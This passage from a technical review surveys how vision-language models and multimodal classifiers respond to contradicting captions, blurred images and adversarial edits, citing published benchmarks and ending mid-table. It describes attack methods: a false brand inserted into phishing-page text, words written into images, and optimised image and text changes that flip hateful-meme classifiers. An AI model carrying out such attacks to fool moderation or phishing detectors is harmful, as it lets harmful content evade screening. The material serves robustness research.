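*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that models invent images because a model that ignores images can do almost as well on the usual training objective as one that uses them, and because the training data contain no missing or mismatched images. When the image is missing, the model describes the kind of picture that usually accompanies such a question. Published pictures tend to show something noteworthy, which could explain why Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases more often than normal findings when Asadi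 and colleagues repeatedly asked it to diagnose medical images that did not exist.

How much a model can lose from a damaged image depends on how much the image contributed. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, the nine models averaged about 88% on MMBench with images and 41% without, a difference of 47 points. On MMMU-Pro, they averaged 36% with images and 24% without, a difference of only 12 points. The strongest zoom blur lowered the MMMU-Pro average by about 9 points, more than three quarters of what the images had contributed.

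A better model can therefore look more fragile. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, it scored 35.2% on clean MMMU-Pro images and lost 8.9 points under the strongest upsampling. The version that reasons before answering scored 50.0% on clean images and lost 23.1 points, which left it about as accurate as the direct version under the same upsampling.

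## A contradicting caption with a clean image

When the image is clean, any accuracy a model loses after a contradicting caption is added is due to the caption. Open models from 2024 usually lost a lot of accuracy this way, while that year's best proprietary models lost little.

### Ten models from 2024

Deng and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy on 5,500 questions: 1,000 each about everyday photos, scanned documents and mathematical figures, and 2,500 about the brands that phishing pages imitate. Ten models, all from 2024, answered every question from the image alone, then with matching, contradicting and irrelevant text in turn. The table shows the percentage accuracy of eight of these models on photos and documents.

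| Model | Photo alone | Photo, irrelevant text | Photo, contradicting text | Document alone | Document, irrelevant text | Document, contradicting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 78.8 | 70.8 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 72.1 | 51.6 | 69.4 | 67.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 83.7 | 50.8 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 57.5 |
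| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 76.5 | 49.3 | 74.0 | 74.7 | 38.4 |
| Phi3.5 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 35.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 79.6 | 42.9 | 64.0 | 62.7 | 15.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 79.4 | 28.7 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 10.0 |

On photos, contradicting captions lowered the six open models' scores by 27 to 51 percentage points. Irrelevant Wikipedia passages lowered none of the ten models' scores on photos by more than 3.3 points, so the longer prompt explains very little of the drop. Irrelevant text did more harm on the maths questions, where it lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 7.9 points, but contradicting text lowered it by 28.4.

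On photos, Claude Sonnet scored slightly higher with a contradicting caption than with no caption, but irrelevant text raised its score by 2.7 points more, so the gain doesn't show that false captions helped it. With contradicting captions, it scored 2.4 points lower on documents and 7.0 points lower on maths than with the image alone.

The three LLaVA-NeXT models lost more than three quarters of their accuracy on documents. They were also the weakest of the ten at reading documents without added text, so they had less visual evidence to counter the captions.

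Three of the models did considerably better with the photo and a contradicting caption than with only an irrelevant passage and no photo, so they still got useful information from the picture. Without the photo, GPT-4o answered 18.7% of the photo questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 24.4% and Molmo-7B-D 35.4%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's 28.7% with a contradicting caption is low enough that it might have done as well without the photo, but Deng and colleagues don't report its score without photos.

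Qwen2-VL-7B's results show why the text preference ratio can't replace accuracy. Its ratio under contradicting captions was only 29%, the third lowest of the ten models, yet its accuracy on photos fell by 35 points. Following the text could explain at most 29 of those points, even if it led to a wrong answer every time. The rest must come from answers that matched neither the model's image-only answer nor its text-only answer. Some of these may have been the caption's answer worded differently, since the team counted only exact matches.

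These losses are mostly larger than those from blur. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, the strongest zoom blur lowered newer open models' accuracy on MMBench by 10 to 13 points, although extreme upsampling lowered it by about 30. The comparison is rough because the two studies share no models or questions, and a multiple-choice test like MMBench limits how far accuracy can fall.

### A false brand name in a web page

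The phishing test is closer to a real attack. Deng and colleagues gave the models a screenshot and up to 5,000 characters of text from the page's code. They instructed the models to treat the screenshot as the main source and warned that the text might contain an attack. For the attack, the researchers inserted the invented brand "MobrisPremier" into the genuine page text.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet named the right brand about 90% of the time, whether or not they were given a false one. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell only from 89.7% to 86.5%, even though contradicting captions had reduced its accuracy on photos by about 40%. Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%.

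Irrelevant text often lowered scores more than the attack did. Phi3.5 scored 84.4% from the screenshot alone, 60.7% when the page text contained the false brand, and 16.4% when a Wikipedia passage replaced the page text. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 70.2% with the Wikipedia passages.

The design of the two conditions probably explains part of this. The attack added a line to text that still contained clues to the real brand, such as "Adobe® PDF Reader®", while the irrelevant condition replaced the whole text. The prompt also required a brand name even when the model was uncertain, and Wikipedia passages are full of names. In cases where LLaVA-NeXT-7B's screenshot answer and passage answer differed and it gave one of the two, it gave the passage answer 70% of the time. A passage that is harmless when the question is "What green vegetable is on the pizza?" can therefore supply a wrong answer when any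 name would seem to fit the question.

### What makes a model follow the text

Deng and colleagues varied several conditions, including the text's relevance, to find out when models rely on text. They used BM25, a search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, to retrieve passages that resembled the question but had nothing to do with the photo. The models followed these passages more often when the match was closer. With the best-matching passages, Molmo-7B-D's text preference ratio rose above 10%, still far below its 59% for contradicting captions. Whether the text answers the question apparently matters much more than how many words the two share.

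Phi3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the image, whether the text matched the image, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The reported results for this test cover only that model.

In the LLaVA-NeXT family, versions with larger language models followed contradicting captions less often. The text preference ratio fell from 85.5% with 7 billion parameters to 74.4% with 13 billion and 67.6% with 34 billion. The 7-billion version followed matching text 86.3% of the time, so it hardly distinguished between right and wrong captions. The 13-billion version followed matching text 12 points more often than contradicting text, and the gap was no larger for the 34-billion version.

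Asking a model to focus on the image made little difference. Replacing "Please focus on the text to answer the question" with the same request about the image lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%. Under contradicting captions, the request to focus on the image raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 50.8% to 54.8% and LLaVA-NeXT-7B's from 28.7% to 34.3%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised their accuracy to 82.7% and 71.3%, respectively.

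The last factor was how certain the model was about each input on its own. The team measured certainty as

$$\tilde{P} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where $P_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token of its answer and $n$ is the number of tokens. The root keeps long answers from looking uncertain merely because they multiply more probabilities. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the certainty is $\sqrt{0.36}$, or 0.6.

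Deng and colleagues measured how certain models were of their answers from the image alone and from the text alone, and sorted the questions into three groups by each score. When models were certain about one source and uncertain about the other, they tended to follow the one they were certain about. When they were uncertain about both, they often gave an answer that matched neither. A contradicting caption is therefore most likely to mislead a model on questions it finds hard to answer from the image, even when the image is sharp.

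### When models follow the image instead

Deng and colleagues call the tendency to follow text "blind faith in text", but some of the same models favour images on other tasks. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2-VL-7B and two larger open models. They altered the text by rule or by hand instead of having a language model write false captions. For example, they contradicted the plot of a convex function by multiplying every coefficient in its formula by minus one, so that the formula described a concave function.

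They then calculated a score by subtracting the percentage of answers that followed the text from the percentage that followed the image, so a positive score means the model followed the image more often. They counted only items the model had answered correctly when image and text agreed. The table compares GPT-4o's score on each task with its percentage accuracy when given the original text alone and the image alone.

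| Task | Text alone | Image alone | Image minus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two points in a network connected? | 92.9 | 96.0 | +52.3 |
| Is a function convex or concave? | 94.1 | 92.5 | −65.2 |
| Where does a polynomial equal zero? | 34.7 | 98.8 | +42.3 |
| Science questions | 92.9 | 84.8 | +19.1 |
| Is a statement about objects' positions true? | 98.8 | 67.7 | +6.9 |

Accuracy explains the polynomial result but not the others. The plots marked the answers in red, while GPT-4o could solve the formula only about a third of the time. GPT-4o judged convexity about equally well from a formula and from a plot, yet it followed the formula far more often. It judged object positions much more accurately from the description than from the photo, but leaned slightly towards the photo.

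The preference also changed with difficulty within a task. Models mostly followed the formula for polynomials of degree 1 and shifted towards the plot from degree 2 on. For networks, where the text was a table listing every connection, most models followed only the picture once there were 32 or more connections. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that models use whichever input seems easier.

This fits reasonably well with the results of Deng and colleagues, whose captions state the wrong answer plainly, with no calculation needed. The descriptions of object positions also state their answer outright, and on that task the other four models leaned towards the text by 55 to 74 points. GPT-4o was the exception, and it had also resisted the contradicting captions on photos fairly well. So a formula that contradicts a plot may do little to mislead a model that a one-sentence caption fools easily.

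A stronger preference for images appears in newer models that also process sound. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these models on 1,000 examples. Each example combined a picture, a recording and a short sentence such as "the bird is squawking", all three about different subjects. The models had to choose which of three options best described what the example was "mainly about". Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the picture's subject 72% of the time and the sentence's subject 7% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose the picture's subject 82% of the time.

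Eight of the ten models chose the picture more than half of the time. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the sentence in 52% of cases. Without the recording, these two also favoured the picture, so adding a third input can change whether a model prefers the picture or the sentence.

None of these percentages are error rates, because the question has no correct answer. Its wording may also favour the picture. Someone shown a photo of a violin above a line about a squawking bird could reasonably say that the whole thing is mainly about a violin. Deng and colleagues instead asked about a detail of the photo and provided a sentence about that same detail. The two studies also share no models, so the newer models' preference for images could come from better training or from the easier test.

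### Tempting captions and newer models

A third study, *Moground* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has correct answers and includes models from 2026, but its test captions don't contradict the image. They describe the picture but support no answer to the question, so they fall between the irrelevant and contradicting captions of Deng and colleagues. For example, one caption describes two scenes from Greek mythology in a painted ballroom, while the question asks about the colour of a flag. The flag is visibly pink, but the caption doesn't mention it.

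The team built the MoGround dataset from real captions of photos, charts, paintings and medical scans. A language model wrote four-option multiple-choice questions, and a model then answered each one from the image alone, from the caption alone and from both. The team kept an image question only if the model got it right with the image alone and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. The full dataset also contains questions that only the caption can answer, which went through the reverse check. Together, the checks removed 74.5% of the candidate questions.

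Two of the researchers independently checked 250 of the remaining items, and each found that about 97% could be answered from the intended input but not from the other. The seven open models in the study also scored no better than chance on the image questions when given only the captions.

The team wrote a second, harder set of 63 image questions by hand. The captions are designed to lead the model to a wrong option. One describes a shop full of straw hats and lists white, blue, green, beige and black among their colours. The question is which colour only one hat has, and the answer is red, the only option the caption leaves out. Another caption accompanies a chart of chewing gum exports, where the correct value for 2017 is about 5.4 million. The caption gives 1 million for the same year, but for a different group of countries.

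The main measure is the flip rate, the share of questions that a model answered correctly from the image alone but got wrong with the caption. The table's first column shows accuracy on the main set without captions. All values are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, image alone | Flip rate, ordinary captions | Flip rate, tempting captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 88 | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
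| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82 | 6.4 | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 78 | 5.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71 | 9.1 | 30.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 68 | 10.8 | 40.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46 | 13.6 | 55.6 |

These rates overstate the loss of accuracy, because a caption can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. On the main set, ordinary captions changed 128 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers from right to wrong and 107 from wrong to right. Across the seven models, the net loss was 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points.

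Some of the flips are also unrelated to what the captions describe. Zhou and colleagues replaced each caption with filler of the same length, made up of empty phrases about conditions being ordinary. Real captions flipped 7.8% of correct answers on average and the filler flipped 3.6%, so almost half of the flips might have happened with any added text. Captions from other pictures of the same type flipped 5.8%, and the original captions with their words shuffled flipped 5.6%. These results are another reason to compare contradicting captions with irrelevant ones instead of with no caption.

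The models that were most accurate from the image alone flipped least. The team fitted one straight line to results from different models, types of picture and both kinds of question:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx 27 - 0.26 \times \text{accuracy from the relevant input alone}$$

Both quantities are percentages, so a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly from the image alone should flip on about 3.6% of them, and a model that answers 50% correctly should flip on about 14%. The correlation was −0.90. When the team shrank the images to make the same model less accurate, its flip rate rose in line with this pattern, so differences in training can't fully explain it. Flip rate was almost unrelated to size across these models, which come from several families and have 2 to 8 billion parameters.

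A model's lead for the right answer also predicted which answers would flip. Zhou and colleagues measured this lead without the caption, as the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the best wrong option. When the lead is small, the caption needs to shift the scores only slightly to change the answer. On the main set, when a question that later flipped was paired with one that didn't, the flipped one had the smaller lead about 87% of the time. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' finding that models rely on text when they are uncertain about the image.

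The asymmetry between images and text was less consistent. The team also paired irrelevant pictures with text questions from reading comprehension exams, which were hard enough for the models to make mistakes. Four of the seven models flipped more often when a picture accompanied a text question than when a caption accompanied a photo question. The two Qwen2.5-VL models did the opposite, and InternVL3-8B showed no clear difference. Models may therefore be easier to distract from the kind of input they handle less well, which for many is text.

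Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, two proprietary models from 2026, also answered the hand-written questions. Gemini flipped on 5 of 55 correct answers (9.1%) and Claude on 7 of 60 (11.7%), a difference that means little on such a small set. The seven open models averaged 27.4%, but two older open models, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each flipped on 11.3%, about the same as Claude and only slightly more than Gemini. A truthful but tempting caption can therefore still mislead recent proprietary models. MoGround's test sets don't measure how often an outright false caption would mislead them.

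### False words inside the picture

CLIP classifies images without a caption, so an attacker who wants to contradict the picture in words has to put the words in the image. Researchers call this a typographic attack. In the opening example, the attacker could stick a note reading "cat" on the dog's collar or edit the word into the image file. The photo still shows a dog, so the correct label is still "dog".

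The attack works only if the image encoder responds to the word's meaning, not just the shapes of its letters. Burbi and colleagues' results suggest that CLIP's encoder can do this with words printed on memes.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the photo had a similarity of 0.27 to "A photo of a dog" and 0.22 to "A photo of a cat". Suppose the note lowers the dog similarity by 0.03 and raises the cat similarity by 0.03. "Cat" then scores 0.25 and "dog" 0.24. With a multiplying factor of 100, "cat" is about 2.7 times as probable as "dog" ($e^1 \approx 2.7$).

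A fair test of this attack needs a control image with an unrelated word on the note, in the same size and place, because any note also covers part of the dog. Without this control, an experimenter could mistake the effect of covering the dog's muzzle for the effect of the word.

Generative models can face the same attack. Unlike a caption, a word written in the image reaches them as part of the image, so instructing them to trust the image over the text gives no protection. A model that learned to ignore false captions by relying more on its image tokens could even become easier to fool with a false sign.

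## Classifiers trained to label image-text pairs

A fusion classifier learns from labelled pairs how well each input predicts the label. If every training photo of an animal has a caption that names the animal correctly, the classifier can get a perfect training score from the captions alone, and nothing in training penalises it for ignoring the photos. A contradicting caption would then probably mislead it almost every time. If the training captions were random, the classifier would learn to ignore them, and the same false caption would have little effect. A generative model also picks up such habits, but its prompt can at least specify which input the question is about, while a meme or sentiment classifier gets no such instruction.

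A classifier can also learn to balance images and text badly. Verma, Vinay and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions*, trained classifiers to sort Reddit posts into the categories creepy, rage, gore and happy. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier puts wrong posts into a category or misses posts that belong there. A classifier given only the images scored 0.941, and one given only the text scored 0.732. The classifier given both scored 0.793, so it would have scored much higher if it had ignored the text. On tweets about natural disasters, the text was more useful (0.713, against 0.429 for images), and combining the two raised the score slightly, to 0.734.

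### Testing whether a classifier combines its inputs

The simplest way to use both inputs is to compute one score for the text $t$ and another for the image $v$, and add them:

$$f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)$$

In an additive classifier like this, a caption shifts the total by the same amount whatever image it accompanies, so the classifier can't give a caption less weight when the image contradicts it. That would require an interaction, meaning that the effect of the text depends on the image.

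Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, measure how much of a classifier's accuracy depends on interactions. They run the trained classifier on every text in the test set paired with every image, which produces a large number of deliberately mismatched pairs. From these scores they calculate the additive model that comes closest to the original. For text $t_i$ and its own image $v_i$, among $N$ test items, the new score is

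$$\hat f(t_i,v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i,v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j,v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j,v_k)$$

The first term is the text's average score over all images, and the second is the image's average score over all texts. Both contain the overall average, so the third term subtracts it once. If the new scores give the same accuracy as the old ones, the classifier's accuracy didn't depend on any interaction between text and image.

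The table uses invented numbers to work through an example, the skunk meme from the Hateful Memes paper. The classifier labels the meme mean if the score is positive and harmless if it is negative.

| Text | Skunk | Roses | Average for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love the way you smell today" | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| "skunks have a very particular smell" | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Average for the image | 0 | −2 | −1 |

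The additive score for the mean meme is 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1. The same text with roses scores 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, the skunk with the other text also scores −1, and the remaining pair scores −3. The additive classifier still labels all four pairs correctly, even though the meme seems to require reading the picture and the words together. This is possible because only one of the four combinations is mean, so the skunk and the compliment can each get a moderate score that crosses the threshold only when they appear together.

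The result is different if the classifier has to label whether a caption fits its photo. Suppose it gives a score of 2 to a dog photo with a dog caption and to a cat photo with a cat caption, and −2 to both mismatched pairs. The scores for each photo and each caption then average 0, so all four additive scores are 0 and accuracy is no better than chance. An additive classifier therefore can't detect mismatched captions in general, however accurate it is at other tasks.

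Hessel and Lee first applied the test to LXMERT, a transformer that relates words to parts of the picture, on two sets of questions about images. The designers had balanced both sets so that neither the image nor the question would be enough alone to find the answer. Without interactions between the two, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on one set and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other.

Hessel and Lee then trained several classifiers on seven tasks built from social media posts, such as recognising the sentiment of a tweet or the intent behind an Instagram post. On six of the seven, removing interactions barely changed the best classifier's score, and the classifier chose the same label as its additive version in more than 95% of cases. On the other task, classifying how a tweet's text relates to its image, the score fell from 53.4 to 51.0. Some of the classifiers, including LXMERT,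 were capable of using interactions. Hessel and Lee caution that the results apply only to the models and data they tested, and that a better model might find interactions that these ones missed. On most of these tasks, though, a caption probably had about the same effect on the classifiers they tested whether it fitted the photo or contradicted it.

### Text reliance in meme classifiers

Even if a classifier only adds two scores, one can dominate. Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024), in *Text or Image?*, found signs that the text dominates in classifiers of hateful memes. They trained three classifiers on one of three meme datasets at a time and tested them on all three. After training on memes about Covid-19 and the US election, one classifier, UNITER, scored 0.79 on memes of that kind, but 0.45 on misogynistic memes and 0.48 on the Hateful Memes dataset.

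On unfamiliar datasets, classifiers given only the text did about as well as those also given the image. A text-only version of BERT, a language model, averaged 0.51, while the three meme classifiers averaged 0.47 to 0.55. The team concludes that what the classifiers learn from images doesn't carry over to new kinds of memes. The comparison isn't quite even, because BERT had trained on about 107,000 hate speech posts and the meme classifiers on at most 10,000 memes. A text-only classifier trained on the same few memes might have done worse.

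The team also used Shapley values to estimate how much each input contributed to a late-fusion classifier's answers. The method repeatedly selects a random set of a meme's words and image patches, adds one more word or patch, and records how much the output changes. On average, the words accounted for 83% of the total. An earlier study that the team cites used a gradient-based method and found that images counted twice as much as text in detecting memes about Covid-19. Such estimates evidently depend a lot on the method and the model.

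A swap test gives more direct evidence. The team made harmless versions of 100 hateful memes about famous people, either by replacing the person in the picture or by rewriting the text. The late-fusion classifier trained on Hateful Memes scored 0.75 on the rewritten texts but only 0.43 on the replaced pictures. Across all versions of the classifier, the gap averaged 0.18, although it was only 0.03 for the one trained on memes about Covid-19 and the election. These classifiers often fail to detect that a new picture has changed the meaning of the same words, so editing the text would be a better way to change a meme's label.

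### Simple noise on memes

Damaged images can still affect a classifier that relies on text. *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) tested the same three types of classifier on the same three datasets, with changes that anyone could make in an image editor. The table shows the percentage drop in F1, averaged over the three classifiers. Negative values are improvements.

| Change | Misogynistic memes | Hateful Memes | Covid-19 and election memes |
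|---|---|---|---|
| The word "LOVE" in tiny print | 0.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Blur on the text only | 1.1 | −0.3 | 8.2 |
| Black and white specks on the text only | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| Many specks on the whole image | 5.0 | 2.9 | 12.3 |
| Newspaper-style dots | 10.0 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Strong random swapping of pixels | 6.0 | 4.3 | 27.1 |
| "LOVE" plus specks on the image | 9.4 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Changes to the whole image usually did more harm than changes to the text. But the classifiers got their text from software that read it off the altered image, as it might on a real platform, so damage to the whole image could also garble the words. The 27% drop may come partly from text that the software could no longer read.

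The small drops on Hateful Memes aren't good evidence of robustness either. The classifiers scored only 61 to 64 out of 100 before any attack, and guessing would score about 50 on this balanced test, so their scores had little room to fall before reaching chance.

The "LOVE" attack is the closest of these to a misleading caption, since it adds a word that suggests the opposite of hate. It had almost no effect, but the word was only five pixels high, so the software may not have read it. "CARESS" produced the same results, as expected if neither word reached the classifier as text.

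### Optimised changes to memes

Evtimov and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker searches for the most harmful change. They call the intermediate levels of access "gray box" because the attacker knows only part of the system. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong at three levels of access.

| Attacker | Changes to the image | Changes to the text |
|---|---|---|
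| No expertise, random changes | 5–8% | 9–15% |
| Has the training data | 44% | 16–19% |
| Has the complete model | up to 98% | 25–30% |

The text changes included typos, emojis, split words and letters in unusual fonts. In the first row, they were light enough that people could still read the message. Scrambling the text until nobody could read it, still without any access to the model, flipped about as many answers as the full-access search did.

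An attacker without access to the training data can also exploit a public component of the classifier. Three of the six classifiers used a ready-made object detector. An attacker who had only this detector could flip 45% of answers, while a skilled outsider who practised on other public models managed 12 to 17%. The 98% in the table applies only to the other three classifiers. On the three that used the detector, the full-access attack reached only 24%. Evtimov and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound, because their search could not work directly through the step in which the detector selects objects.

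The optimised image attacks did far more harm than the text attacks, even though Evtimov and colleagues describe the classifiers as heavily dependent on text. One likely reason is that this dependence describes how the classifiers handle ordinary memes, not optimised images. Another is that a search can slightly adjust thousands of pixel values, while a short text offers few edits that people would overlook. But when the changes were random, light text edits flipped slightly more answers than image noise did. Nobody matched the two in strength, so even this comparison can't show which input is more fragile.

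The type of fusion mattered little when the team attacked one input at a time. It may matter more for joint attacks, which the team made by simply combining an altered image with an altered text. Using only the training data, a joint attack fooled the mid-fusion classifier on 73% of the memes it had classified correctly, and one of the early-fusion classifiers on 67%.

None of this tests a contradicting caption, because the altered memes had to keep their meaning for human readers. The attack through the object detector comes closer. It changes the pixels of a hateful meme until the detector's output resembles its output for the picture in a harmless meme with the same words. In the skunk example, people would still see a skunk, but the classifier would receive features close to those of roses. The caption is unchanged, and the mismatch is between its words and what the classifier extracts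 from the picture.

### Removing the link between image and text

Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, designed a "decoupling attack" specifically against fusion. It deletes small pieces of the image, the text or both. The attack first finds the pieces whose removal changes the model's combined image-text vector. It then removes combinations of these pieces, starting with the smallest, until the model's answer changes.

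| Model and task | Success rate, decoupling | Share of input removed | Success rate, optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, questions about photos | 100% | 1.16% | 79.77% |
| Late fusion, hateful memes | 97.25% | 16.93% | 59.11% |
| MMBT (early fusion), hateful memes | 83.33% | 5.73% | 47.19% |

An optimised text attack succeeded on 49.3% of the photo questions and on none of the memes. The optimised image attack altered more than 90% of the input, but it is designed to change many pixels slightly, while decoupling is designed to change as few pieces as possible. The share of altered input is therefore a poor basis for comparing the two, and Vishwamitra and colleagues say they don't intend a direct comparison.

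Some attacks succeeded by deleting only part of the image, some by deleting only part of the text, and others needed both. After the team added 247 altered memes to MMBT's training data, the retrained model labeled nearly all of them correctly but still failed on newly altered ones.

Covering the object a question is about removes the evidence for the right answer, much as blur does, so the attack doesn't create a mismatch despite its name. Deleting a word from a meme can also change its correct label, so some of the answers counted as successful attacks may be correct.

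### Added text that fits the post

Verma and colleagues' experiments come the closest of these to testing a misleading caption. Their attack, cross-modal dilution, leaves the image and the original text intact and adds text on the same topic. A program picks keywords from the post and names large objects in the picture. A language model then fills in words around these keywords until they form sentences.

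The language model first learns to write like the posts in the dataset by reconstructing them from their keywords. A second training stage also rewards it for text that makes the classifier choose a wrong category. The attacker therefore needs the classifier during training, unlike someone who simply writes a false caption.

The classifier uses mid fusion. The team compared dilution with simpler additions, most of which need no access to the classifier. The table shows F1 scores for the main ones.

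| Added text | Disaster tweets | Reddit sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.793 |
| Random web address | 0.705 | 0.773 |
| Keywords from the text and image | 0.706 | 0.774 |
| Automatic caption of the image (SCST) | 0.666 | 0.671 |
| Text from the post with the most similar image | 0.642 | 0.665 |
| Continuation by GPT-2 trained on the dataset | 0.628 | 0.652 |
| Cross-modal dilution | 0.564 | 0.614 |

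Dilution lowered both scores by about 23%. On the disaster tweets, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 71.8%. Length could explain part of the effect, since the added text averaged 38 words, compared with 12 in the original tweets. But when the team cut or repeated the additions so that each method inserted about 20 words, dilution still lowered F1 to 0.571, compared with 0.693 for repeated random web addresses.

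The text from another post is the closest here to a real mismatched caption, since people wrote it about a different picture. Without any optimisation, it reduced F1 by 0.09 on the disaster tweets and 0.13 on the Reddit posts. However, the two pictures were very similar, so the borrowed text may often have fitted reasonably well.

Automatic captions also lowered the scores, although they were meant to describe the picture correctly. In Deng and colleagues' tests, by contrast, matching captions made a generative model more accurate. The difference probably comes from training. A classifier trained on short, emotional posts has had little exposure to plain descriptions of photos, so an accurate caption can disrupt it almost as much as one from another picture. Verma and colleagues also point to the difference in style between such posts and the automatic captions.

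To check whether the diluted posts looked realistic, the team asked people to rate how likely each one was to be a real social media post. The diluted posts averaged 3.38 out of 5 and the originals 3.61, a difference small enough to be chance. But these ratings don't show whether the original category was still correct. One tweet, about children in Puerto Rico who couldn't attend school, was labeled "affected individuals". The added text mentioned a damaged roof and building, and the classifier changed its answer to "infrastructure damage". The team counted this as an error, but someone reading the longer post might well have agreed with the classifier.

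## A contradicting caption and a degraded image together

A model that can handle either a blurred image or a wrong caption may fail when both occur together. Barua and colleagues studied this combination by damaging the image and the text of each item independently.

Their 2,765 items each combine an image with a passage that supports a different answer. One thousand items are about scanned documents and another thousand are about everyday photos, both with contradicting texts from Deng and colleagues. The other 765 are about real-world scenes, for example the colour of a traffic light, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote their passages. Every item came in 36 versions, one for each combination of six levels of blur (from none to 32 pixels) and six levels of text noise (from an intact passage to entirely random words).

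The team ran four open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and recorded the log-odds between the two answers. Positive values mean the model favoured the passage's answer, and negative values the image's.

### How damage shifts the preference

Blur shifted the models towards the passage's answer, and text noise shifted them towards the image's. Most of these shifts were gradual. The exception was Qwen3.5-4B on documents, where a blur of only 2 pixels moved the average preference from the image to the passage.

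Small print probably explains this. The team had first resized all images to a similar number of pixels, which shrinks an average scanned page to about a quarter of its original width. At that size, even a slight blur can erase the strokes of the letters.

The same model could also favour different inputs on different tasks. When both the image and the passage were undamaged, Qwen3.5-4B favoured the image on documents but the passage on real-world scenes.

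These shifts alone don't show how a model combines its inputs. It might blend the two or follow whichever it is more certain about. If it follows the passage, that could be because the passage contains stronger evidence or because the model gives text more weight.

### An additive rule

To separate these explanations, Barua and colleagues derived a rule from Bayes' theorem. Call the text $t$, the image $v$, the question $q$, the text's answer $a_T$ and the image's answer $a_V$. The rule has to predict the log-odds when the model has both inputs:

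$$s_J = \log P(a_T\mid q,t,v) - \log P(a_V\mid q,t,v)$$

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an answer given the evidence is its probability before the evidence, times the probability of the evidence if that answer is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The divisor is the same for both answers, so it cancels out:

$$s_J = \log\frac{P(t,v\mid a_T,q)}{P(t,v\mid a_V,q)} + \log\frac{P(a_T\mid q)}{P(a_V\mid q)}$$

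The last term, $\pi_0$, is the prior, or the model's preference when it has only the question. A model asked for the colour of the sky without a picture or a passage would probably favour "blue" over "grey", so $\pi_0$ is negative if the passage describes a grey sky.

The next step assumes that, once the answer is fixed, the text and the image are independent pieces of evidence. If the sky really is grey, for example, the wording of the passage reveals nothing more about the pixels. The joint probability of text and image is then the product of two separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

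$$s_J = e_T + e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $e_T = \log\frac{P(t\mid a_T,q)}{P(t\mid a_V,q)}$ is the evidence from the text, and $e_V$ is the same expression with the image in place of the text $t$. The text evidence is normally positive and the image evidence negative, because the text and image support opposite answers.

Researchers can measure $e_T$ and $e_V$ without looking inside the model. They run it with the text but no image, which gives log-odds of $e_T + \pi_0$, and subtract the prior $\pi_0$ to get $e_T$. Running it with the image but no text gives $e_V$ in the same way. Blur affects the rule only by bringing $e_V$ closer to zero, and text noise does the same to $e_T$.

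The plain sum assumes that each input counts as much in combination as it does alone. Barua and colleagues dropped this assumption by adding two weights:

$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

The evidence differs from item to item, but the weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are constant for a given model and dataset. Their ratio, $\beta_T/\beta_V$, is the integration bias. A value above 1 means the model gives text evidence more weight than image evidence of equal strength.

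### Testing the rule

To test whether the rule could predict the combined effect from the separate ones, the team estimated its weights only from the 11 versions in which at most one input was damaged. They then predicted the log-odds for the 25 versions in which both were damaged, using items not used in the estimate.

They compared the weighted sum with four alternatives. The first uses whichever input gives the more extreme log-odds on its own. The second is the unweighted sum, and the third adds an interaction term, $\beta_I e_T e_V$, to the weighted sum. The fourth is the weighted sum with an adjustable weight for the prior and an added constant. The table shows $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

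| Model | More certain input only | Plain sum | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with interaction | Weighted sum with adjustable prior |
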